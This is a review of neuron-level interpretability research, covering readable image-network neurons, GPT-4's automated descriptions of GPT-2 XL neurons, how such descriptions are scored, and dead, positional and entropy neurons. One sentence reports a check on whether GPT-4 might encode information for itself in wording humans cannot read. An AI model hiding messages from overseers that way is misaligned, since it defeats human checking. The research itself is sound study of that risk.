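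DeepTech and 雷峰网 describe a more extreme experiment, in which Cammarata cut layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons could still be interpreted, but each responded to a wider range of shapes. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing about ten detectors for particular orientations, and two others responded to round shapes.

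This result is less of a problem for superposition than it may seem. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared space only when they were rare. Curves and edges occur in almost every photograph, though not at every point in it, so an early vision layer is one of the places where superposition should help least. A harder test would be a similar cut to a late layer, which detects rarer things such as particular breeds or machines, and the 300-fold range of sizes comes closer to such a test.

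The small networks' classification accuracy also matters. A network whose only car neuron responds to every kind of car must either confuse those kinds or distinguish them using several neurons together. If it uses several neurons, each may be readable, but the distinction between a taxi and a sports car depends on a pattern across them and would not appear in any single neuron's description.

### Recursive generalization

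Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to several things. His disagreement is about why those things share a neuron.

Under superposition, the things a neuron responds to share it because they don't interfere with one another. Many other groupings would work almost equally well, so knowing one thing a neuron responds to is almost no help in predicting the others. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one thing and extends to related ones during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last items look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron, but each step between them makes sense.

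雷峰网 gives a longer example of a neuron that responds first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

People can find a chain between almost any two concepts if they can choose the links afterwards. If each concept has 20 natural neighbours, three steps can lead to as many as 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 concepts. A plausible path from rapeseed to broccoli is therefore weak evidence that the neuron followed it.

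Records from training are better evidence, because they show the order in which the responses appeared. If the neuron responded to "diy" before "do it yourself", and never to the many phrases unrelated to either, the explanation has passed a test it could have failed. Cammarata says it is now easier to watch neurons grow, and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A fair comparison would also measure whether a single neuron's responses are more closely related than responses picked at random from different neurons in the same layer. If recursive generalization is right, the difference should be large, whereas superposition predicts little difference.

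Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture. The deep layers were still messy, but the least readable neurons he could find were "overgrowing locally into reasonable, adjacent territory". He concludes that even this network was not tangled in the way he and others had thought.

A neuron that responds to related things is easier to describe and remember than one that responds to an arbitrary set. But it may still need a long description, and a weight between two such neurons can still stand for many relationships. If those relationships are similar, one summary may cover most of them, but it is hard to see what that summary would be for "iy" and "do it yourself".

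### How much the 99% shows

The 99–100% figure is the share of neurons counted as "easily interpretable", so it depends on how that term is defined. Cammarata's summary includes neither a rubric nor the number of people who rated the neurons. He has made the network available to browse, so readers can judge it for themselves.

The count needs a control because even arbitrary directions in a network tend to look interpretable. Judges could look at images for real neurons mixed with images for random combinations of neurons, without knowing which were which. If they called 99% of the neurons interpretable, the neurons would clearly be special if the figure for the combinations were 10%, but much less so if it were 80%. The old estimate of about 5% for InceptionV1 suggests that judges do not find a theme everywhere, but the judges behind that estimate used different tools.

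Both the tools and the architecture changed between the 5% and 99% figures, and retraining the original architecture helps separate their effects. According to 雷峰网, the new tools made InceptionV1 much easier to interpret. But Cammarata still calls its deep layers messy, so a good part of the increase probably comes from the architecture.

Neurons in the last layer are also easier to describe. The layer feeds directly into the scores for 1,000 named categories, so a neuron that stands for a category or a group of similar ones already has an obvious description. This can't explain the contrast with InceptionV1, whose last layer has the same position. But it does mean the figure shouldn't be applied to the middle layers, where neurons deal with shapes and textures that may have no everyday name.

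None of this makes existing networks with the old architecture easier to read. The original InceptionV1 still has a messy last layer, and replacing it with a ConvNeXt would mean explaining a different network. The situation is better for most current language models because transformers already have residual connections. If those are the main cause, InceptionV1 was a misleading guide to later networks. But transformers differ from image networks in many other ways, so the evidence has to come from language models themselves. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles in one such model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job.

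### Forty-two directions or 2,782 neurons

Even if every neuron in a layer is readable, a list of neurons may not be the best description of the layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each component usually combines many neurons.

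In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the first 42 components account for 80% of the variance in activations. Matching that share with individual neurons requires the 2,782 that vary most, about two thirds of the layer.

Components were certain to do better in this comparison because the method picks the directions that capture the most variance. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, for example, the first component captures 95% of their combined variance, while either neuron alone has 50%. The size of the gap is still informative. A ratio of 66 to 1 means that the neurons in this layer largely vary together, so thousands of separate descriptions would repeat much of the same information.

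A direction with high variance may not matter for classification, so Dey and colleagues also removed directions and measured how well AlexNet still classified. In most layers, removing the top components hurt classification more than removing the same number of top neurons. This is some evidence that the network uses the components, but removing a component also removes more activity than removing a neuron, which may explain part of the difference.

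To compare how easy components and neurons are to interpret, the researchers showed 22 people rows of images ordered from one end of a component's or neuron's range to the other. Each person saw one row in the right order and one shuffled row, and had to pick the one with a coherent progression. On average, people did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was largest in one early layer and the first two fully connected layers. Unlike a researcher's judgement that a neuron is "easily interpretable", this test has right and wrong answers. But it measures whether people can see a gradual change, which they may manage without being able to say what is changing. People could also do badly on the test with a neuron that responds to only one thing, even if that neuron is simple to describe.

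A layer can have readable neurons and still vary mainly along a few directions, so the results do not directly contradict Cammarata's. In the addition network, most neurons had formulas, and only ten directions mattered for the output. In an image network, a hundred neurons for different dogs might each be readable and also rise and fall together, making "dog" one component. That component describes the layer more briefly, but the ReLU acts on individual neurons, so an account of how the network computes "dog" still has to include them.

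Dey and colleagues recommend against basing explanations on neurons in "networks like AlexNet". AlexNet has no residual connections, which are one of the features that distinguish Cammarata's readable network from the original InceptionV1. Dey and colleagues also produced images for the components of two residual networks and a vision transformer, but they compared components with neurons only in AlexNet. Repeating the comparison on Cammarata's network would show whether neurons that are easier to read individually also vary more independently.

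## GPT-2 XL: a language model describes 307,200 neurons

The circuits team spent thousands of hours on InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. At ten minutes per neuron, describing them all would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a much larger language model, to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They published each description with a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The initial idea came from Cammarata, who had argued three years earlier that most neurons are readable, but the 2023 scores suggested that most are not.

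### Describe, simulate, score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first step of the OpenAI team's method, then tests changes to it. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, listing each token with its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

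GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token in some new excerpts, a step researchers call simulation.

Finally, the team compared the predictions with the real activations, usually on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts on which the neuron was very active. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that most neurons activate rarely, so random text alone may contain too few activations to test a description.

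The score is the correlation between the two lists of numbers:

score = Σ (real − average real) × (predicted − average predicted) / √(Σ (real − average real)² × Σ (predicted − average predicted)²)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

The team also tried a test that involves the rest of the network. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation:

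ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

This test is closer to what a neuron does for the network, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to run again for every neuron. The team found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, because GPT-4 might have been passing information to itself in wording that people would not understand.

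### A score worked by hand

One neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to "together", but only after "get". It is among the examples that Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, take from the OpenAI work. Suppose GPT-4 misses the condition and describes the neuron as responding to "the word 'together'". On the six tokens of "get together, work together." the result might look like this (the activations are invented):

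| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus average | Predicted minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| get | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| together | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| , | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| work | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| together | 0 | 6 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| . | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The products add up to 24, the squares of the fourth column to 30, and the squares of the fifth to 48, so the score is 24 / √(30 × 48) ≈ 0.63. A description that included "after 'get'" could score 1.

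The same predictions score much worse on the share of variance explained, the measure defined earlier. Their average squared error is 36 / 6 = 6 and the variance of the real activations is 30 / 6 = 5, which gives 1 − 6/5 = −0.2, worse than always guessing the average. Correlation is higher because it ignores the scale of the predictions. With the best possible rescaling, these predictions would explain 0.63², or 40%, of the variance. By the same rule, a score of 0.8 corresponds to at most 64% of the variance and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

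### Scores across the network

OpenAI's announcement, published under the same title as the paper, reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700 such neurons in the published data, or 0.6% of the network. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10.

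Scores fell with depth, and most of the 1,000 best-described neurons were in early layers. One likely reason is that early neurons often respond to particular tokens, which are easy to name, while later ones depend more on context. Scores also fell sharply on larger models, which was discouraging because the team hoped to eventually use the method on the largest ones.

Cammarata wrote in 2026 that the project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". That is about 5,200 neurons, three times as many as Huang and colleagues counted at 0.8 or above, so the measure must have been looser than that threshold.

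A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 failed to find the right one, or that GPT-4 found it but simulated the neuron badly. GPT-4's limitations explain at least some of the low scores, since people wrote better descriptions and were better at simulating neurons. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its description and revised it based on the neuron's responses.

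Changing the prompt improved scores only a little. Lee and colleagues thought a long list of tokens and numbers might be hard to read, so they tried showing the plain text followed by the tokens with high activations. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it rose only from 0.121 to 0.124.

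The same study shows that people can rate a description highly even when it is little help in predicting a neuron's activations. Five of its authors rated descriptions of neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, comparing each one with a display of the neuron's activations. They gave GPT-4's descriptions in the original format an average of 4.4 out of 5. Descriptions produced in the same way, for neurons chosen by the same rule, scored only 0.23 in simulation. Part of that gap comes from the simulator, a version of GPT-3.5.

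The OpenAI team also tested whether something other than single neurons could be described better. They started with a random direction in the activations of layer 10, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. GPT-4 described and simulated the direction as if it were a neuron. The team then adjusted the weights so that the real activations matched the simulated ones more closely, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, nearly five times as high as the layer's neurons.

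GPT-4 could therefore describe and simulate some directions in this layer well. But the comparison with neurons favours the directions, because the search could adjust them to raise the score, while training had already fixed the neurons.

### What the strongest activations leave out

GPT-4 saw only five excerpts out of 60,000 for each neuron. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect such a small sample might miss. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and set each of its neurons to zero in turn. For every image in a test set of 50,000, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and added up the changes, ignoring whether each was an improvement:

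| Images, strongest activations first | Share of images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

An image among the top 100 matters about seven or eight times as much as an average one. But the top 100 are so few that 98.5% of the effect comes from other images. Earlier methods for describing vision neurons relied on samples of 15 or 100 images.

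Language models may be less extreme. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a recent Qwen model have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. Those ranges still cover 6% of all activations, several hundred times the share of text that GPT-4 saw for each neuron in GPT-2 XL.

A neuron sometimes responds weakly to something different from what activates it most strongly, which makes weaker activations more of a problem. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Sled dogs are an obvious link between the two, but nobody would predict the weaker response from pictures of skiers.

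Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole activation range. The formula for this neuron begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

where each word stands for the probability that the image contains that thing. If an image has a 90% chance of containing a snowmobile and a 10% chance of containing a ski, these terms predict an activation of 2.78 × 0.9 + 2.60 × 0.1 ≈ 2.8. A model that matches images with text estimates the probabilities. A search then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would barely improve the prediction.

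Unlike a single phrase, a weighted list of concepts can give each concept a different strength. It also predicts a neuron's activation directly, so no language model has to estimate how active a neuron for "winter sports" should be on a picture of a husky. The researchers used one model to find the concepts and another to test them, to keep an error shared by both steps from raising the scores. Their descriptions got ablation scores more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. But a weighted list of ten concepts is harder to remember than a phrase, and it doesn't explain why the concepts belong together.

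### The choice of text

A description also depends on which texts researchers search for examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in the 2021 BERT study mentioned earlier. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites this result as one reason researchers moved away from neurons.

Two annotators can describe the same neuron differently without either making a mistake. Suppose legal terms raise a neuron's activation by 5 and place names raise it by 3. The strongest examples will be full of legal terms in a collection of contracts, but full of place names in a collection of travel writing, which has few legal terms. Each annotator correctly describes the strongest examples in one dataset but misses the other kind of term that activates the neuron.

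This problem could not show up in the GPT-2 XL scores, because OpenAI took the excerpts for both writing and testing the descriptions from the model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged that even a high-scoring description could fail on different kinds of text, since it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim about which words activate the neuron. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, and the researchers put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

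The neuron activated on 64% of the words that fitted its description, and the description fitted only 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for colour words activated on "violet" and "pink" but not "magenta".

These figures may somewhat understate how accurate the descriptions are. The researchers counted any activation above zero, so a description that fit a neuron's strong activations could still score lower because it didn't fit the weak ones. This doesn't explain the errors with "Thursday" and "magenta", where the neuron should have activated but did not.

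A description can contain such errors and still get a perfect score from simulation. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The score uses five excerpts with strong activations, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does, so the mistake will almost certainly go unnoticed, although half of the description is wrong. Huang and colleagues avoided this by deliberately testing the words named in the description.

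Vague wording makes the descriptions hard to check. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL contain "related to". If a neuron's description is "pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should also respond to pasta or only to pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be better for writing such descriptions.

Their second experiment tested whether the network uses a neuron for the concept in its description. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts that it could complete correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". Then they set a neuron to the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is" and left the rest of the input unchanged. If the network got the year from that neuron alone, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

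The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect. This is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it sounds, because if hundreds of neurons carry information about the year, the others will outweigh a change to one, even if its description is perfect. Each neuron in the modular addition network likewise contributed one small term to a shared sum.

Changing many neurons at once is a fairer test. The researchers chose groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, about 80,000 in total. Except in the numbers task, changing the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions had no more effect than changing as many randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by their activations on the relevant words worked much better, and in the first layer the top fifth of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So a limited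 set of neurons did matter for these tasks, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

### A trained describer and several meanings

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained a model to write neuron descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they collected many candidate descriptions for each neuron and scored them by how well a simulator could use them to predict the neuron's activations on new text, much as GPT-4 had done. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring candidates, so that it learned to write good descriptions directly, without having to generate many and select the best.

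The resulting model has 8 billion parameters and writes better descriptions than GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Anyone can run a model of this size on their own hardware, which makes describing a whole network much cheaper. But the model learned from descriptions that scored well in simulation, so it will tend to miss what that test misses, and it still writes only one description per neuron.

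*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's activations into several meanings. One language model lists every plausible trigger for the neuron in its strongest examples. Another breaks the list into single conditions, such as "activates on '#' in Python comments", and an algorithm groups conditions with similar wording. For each group, the system tries to improve one description in up to five rounds. In each round, it writes eight new versions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

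The researchers tried this on four layers in each of three models, with 200 neurons per layer. The table gives the range of layer averages:

| Model | Score before the rewriting | Score after | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

These scores are far above the 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, but the two studies are not directly comparable because they used different simulators and texts. Liu and colleagues also chose the neurons that activated most often, and these neurons may not be typical. Selecting the best of up to 40 versions also raises the score a little by luck, unless the final measurement uses fresh text. Rewriting still raised the score by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer.

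The number of meanings is less convincing. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Llama neuron with six descriptions. One is about isolated symbols such as "#" in code, another about "#" at the start of a Python comment, and a third about the first character of a comment line. Two more are about faulty code and unfinished code. A person might say this neuron responds to comments and fragments of code, and separately to the plus signs that mark added lines. The system first listed "calculate" and "compute" as possible triggers too, but these disappeared when it grouped the conditions. The count of six therefore depends heavily on how finely the algorithm divides the conditions.

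Liu and colleagues measured NeuronScope only against a version of itself without the rewriting. They compared it with Choi and colleagues' older system only through example descriptions, and NeuronScope's are not always better. For one neuron, the older system's description lists American towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often next to a mention of a university. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three descriptions. One names only "Rolla", another covers towns known for particular institutions, and the last covers any town in the world in any context. If the last is true, the other two are redundant, but the examples give little reason to believe it.

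### Automatic description in late 2026

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Testing descriptions has also become cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced five new ways to score them. One changes a feature's activation and assesses whether the effect can be explained. This helped with features that descriptions of their triggers had missed.

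The systems that write descriptions can now also run experiments. An early example was MAIA, which Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built in 2024 for image networks. It could generate a picture, edit it, see how the neuron responded and plan another test. This is closer to how Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors than to GPT-4 reading five excerpts once. Tigges and colleagues now use agents to describe neurons in the Qwen model. A judge given only the description can tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than predicting the activation on every token, but the 2023 descriptions were often wrong even about which words activated a neuron.

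Most of these systems still describe what activates a neuron and leave out what effect the neuron then has. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Shone and Dunlap found a real case in Llama-3.1-8B, where one neuron makes "John" more likely both after a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and after one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Choi and colleagues' system describes this neuron without mentioning the name.

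## Neurons that detect nothing: dead, redundant and confidence-setting units

The OpenAI team asked what makes each neuron in GPT-2 XL fire. For some neurons, even a correct answer explains very little. A neuron may never fire, or it may fire at certain positions whatever the text. It may do nearly the same job as several others, so that removing it changes almost nothing. Or it may lower the model's confidence in its prediction without favouring any particular word.

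### Neurons that almost never fire

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The models use ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero. The researchers ran them on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, legal documents, medical abstracts and code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired.

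The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the second half had practically none, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole model. Larger models generally had more dead neurons. The 350-million-parameter model had none, probably because it applies normalization at a different point from the others.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly deal with single words and short phrases. There are few enough of these that a wide layer can have a separate neuron for each and still have some left over. The largest model they studied has 5,351 neurons that each fire on only a few tokens, usually variants of one word. One fires on "school", "School" and "schools", and its output vector promotes "district" while suppressing "school". Over 80% of these neurons suppress the tokens that trigger them, which helps to clear the current word from the residual stream before the model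 predicts the next one. An explanation that lists only the tokens a neuron fires on can be accurate but omits this effect.

A neuron that stays silent for 20 million tokens may still be able to fire. If it fires on one token in 6.7 million, it has about a 5% chance of never firing in a test of that size. About 27,000 of the 180 billion tokens in OPT's training data would activate such a neuron, so it could have learned something useful from them and still look dead in the test.

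In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found dead neurons in newer models too, and traced them to a fault in training. Gated neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so the researchers counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median and further training would barely change its input weights. In Rnj-1, a gated model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) met both conditions, mostly in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, another recent model, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer did.

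The developers of both models used Muon, a method for turning error signals into weight changes. If a neuron's error signal is much weaker than those of its neighbours, Muon tends to change its weights very little. The neuron then learns little and contributes little, so its next error signal is weak as well. When Dewulf and colleagues altered Muon to change every neuron's weights by an equal amount, the dead neurons disappeared from their own test models, which also predicted text better. OPT is older than Muon, so Muon can't be why its neurons died. But the experiment shows that some dead neurons could have been useful to the network.

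In Rnj-1, 99.8% of the dead neurons were dead on all four datasets tested, which covered web text, code and mathematics, so they are not just code neurons that looked idle on prose. They could still respond to very rare triggers. A neuron that fires on only one token in a million, but ten times as strongly as a typical neuron, has a root-mean-square activation of 10 × √(1/1,000,000), or 1% of the typical level, so it could still count as dead. Dewulf and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

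### Neurons that track position

Some OPT neurons respond to how far into the text a token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position:

I = average over positions p of [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. The score is zero if position makes no difference. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. One that is active 70% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second scores 0.08. This lower score is still above the researchers' threshold of 0.05, so some of the neurons they call positional also depend a good deal on the words.

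The clearest examples are ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest model. Each switches on and off at regular intervals along the text, in a pattern shifted slightly from the others. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant. As in the modular addition network, describing one neuron explains only a small part of what the group computes.

The larger OPT models have no neurons with this striped pattern and track position more loosely. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, also found positional neurons in the first three layers of GPT-2 models. They had not expected this, because these models already receive each token's position as an input. Voita and colleagues trained a small model without that input, and it developed positional neurons anyway, though not striped ones.

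An automatic describer that works from short excerpts can easily miss neurons that fire only late in a text. If GPT-2 XL processed each 64-token excerpt separately, a neuron that fires only after position 500 would have looked dead.

### Neurons that recur, and neurons with near copies

If a neuron has a definite job, another network trained on the same data might develop a similar neuron. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on five copies of GPT-2 Medium that started from different random weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. From each of these correlations they subtracted the best one they found after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons, then averaged the results.

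Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) scored above 0.5. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. These "universal" neurons usually had clear descriptions and tended to fire rarely but strongly. Some responded to particular words, grammatical forms or topics, and 18 of the 26 letters had neurons that responded to them. In later layers, nearly all of the universal neurons raised or lowered the probability of a recognisable set of words, such as years between 1700 and 2050.

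The other 95–99% may still have explanations. The modular addition networks mostly used different frequencies in different training runs, so many of their neurons would fail this test even though the same formulas describe them.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger result in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. In five copies of GPT-2 Small, the share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7% to 5.7% between a quarter and three quarters of the way through training, and over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero had very little effect. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 Small hardly needs 94% of its neurons. That would be so surprising that a short study of one small architecture isn't enough to establish it.

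Many universal neurons also have near copies within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If two neurons have the same input weights and bias, they always have the same activation a, and

a · w₁ + a · w₂ = a · (w₁ + w₂)

If two neurons always activate identically, a single neuron whose output vector is the sum of theirs could replace both without changing the network's output. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons' weights and found very few exact duplicates.

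They think this supports two of their possible explanations. The neurons may agree on common inputs but respond to different rare ones, in which case merging them would lose the rare responses. Or each may estimate the same thing with its own error, so their average is more accurate. If four such neurons have independent errors of the same typical size, their average has half the error of one. Ablating one of the four would therefore make little difference, even if the group is important.

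### Neurons that adjust confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found a puzzling neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet it had almost no direct effect on which word came next. Training penalises large weights, so these had presumably stayed large because they were useful. No later layers could use the neuron's output, so it had to affect the prediction in some other way.

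In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how some neurons set a model's confidence. A model first normalizes the final residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size. It then compares the stream with its token vectors and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the token vectors have almost no component along about a dozen directions in it. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that write almost entirely along those directions. The neurons' output barely affects the token scores directly, but it makes the residual stream vector longer. Normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks every score by the same factor. The tokens keep the same ranking, but their probabilities move closer together. The researchers call these entropy neurons because entropy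 measures how spread out a prediction is.

Suppose a model has to continue "She drank a cup of", and there are only three candidates. Before the neuron fires, the residual stream has length 3. The neuron adds 4 in a direction that the token vectors ignore, at right angles to the rest, so the new length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Normalization now leaves each score at 3/5 of what it was:

| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
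|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5 | 87.6% | 3 | 74.0% |
| coffee | 3 | 11.8% | 1.8 | 22.3% |
| soup | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.7% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. The neuron raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.30 if that word is "tea" and lowers it from 5.13 to 3.30 if it is "soup". If only those two words were ever correct, the neuron would reduce the average loss whenever "soup" was correct more than about one time in twelve.

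On real text, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small makes correct predictions slightly worse and limits the damage from confident mistakes. It is especially important when a passage repeats, because the model's predictions then become very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 again. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. "Fires on repeated text" would fairly describe what triggers the neuron here, but not its function of making the model's predictions less confident.

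To test the mechanism, the researchers set neurons to their average activation and measured the change in loss, once with normalization responding as usual and once with its divisor fixed at the original value. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect of six entropy neurons much smaller. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, so in some models the mechanism is only part of what these neurons do.

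Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested whether entropy neurons depend on LayerNorm by replacing its varying divisor in GPT-2 Medium with a constant and briefly retraining the model. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons then no longer affected the loss, and the model had become overconfident. Retraining with normalization left in place also weakened these neurons, so retraining explains part of the change, but their effect disappeared completely only when normalization was removed.

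Entropy neurons also occur in gated models such as LLaMA2 and Gemma, but they can be harder to find there than in the older design. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) identified entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B whose output vectors were shorter than those of other neurons. In GPT-2 they are unusually long, so a search limited to neurons with long output vectors could miss entropy neurons in other models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used such a search to compare models before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both and concluded that they don't explain why the two differ in confidence. That may be right, but the search could have missed some entropy neurons.

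Other neurons also adjust a calculation without standing for any content. Stolfo and colleagues found some that move the model's predicted word probabilities towards or away from each word's overall frequency. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that effectively switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the start-of-text marker, from which the head usually copies very little.

### Whether "it does nothing" is an explanation

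*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that describing redundant neurons is misleading. A describer given the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly will usually find a theme, even if the activations are noise and the network does not use them. Readers may then believe that the theme influenced the network's decision.

One method, tested on image classifiers, leaves out neurons without a distinct response. It compares a neuron's 99th-percentile activation with its median and drops the neuron if the ratio is too low. For the remaining neurons, it generates new pictures from each proposed description and checks whether they activate the neuron. In one case, pictures of "curly dense coat" did so 98% of the time and pictures of "small round beards" only 26%, so the method rejected the second description.

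Checking descriptions on new pictures is a clear improvement, but the filter doesn't measure whether the network uses a neuron. In a language model, a positional neuron that is equally active throughout the first three quarters of every text would have a ratio near 1. The filter would drop it, although "active in the first three quarters" describes it exactly.

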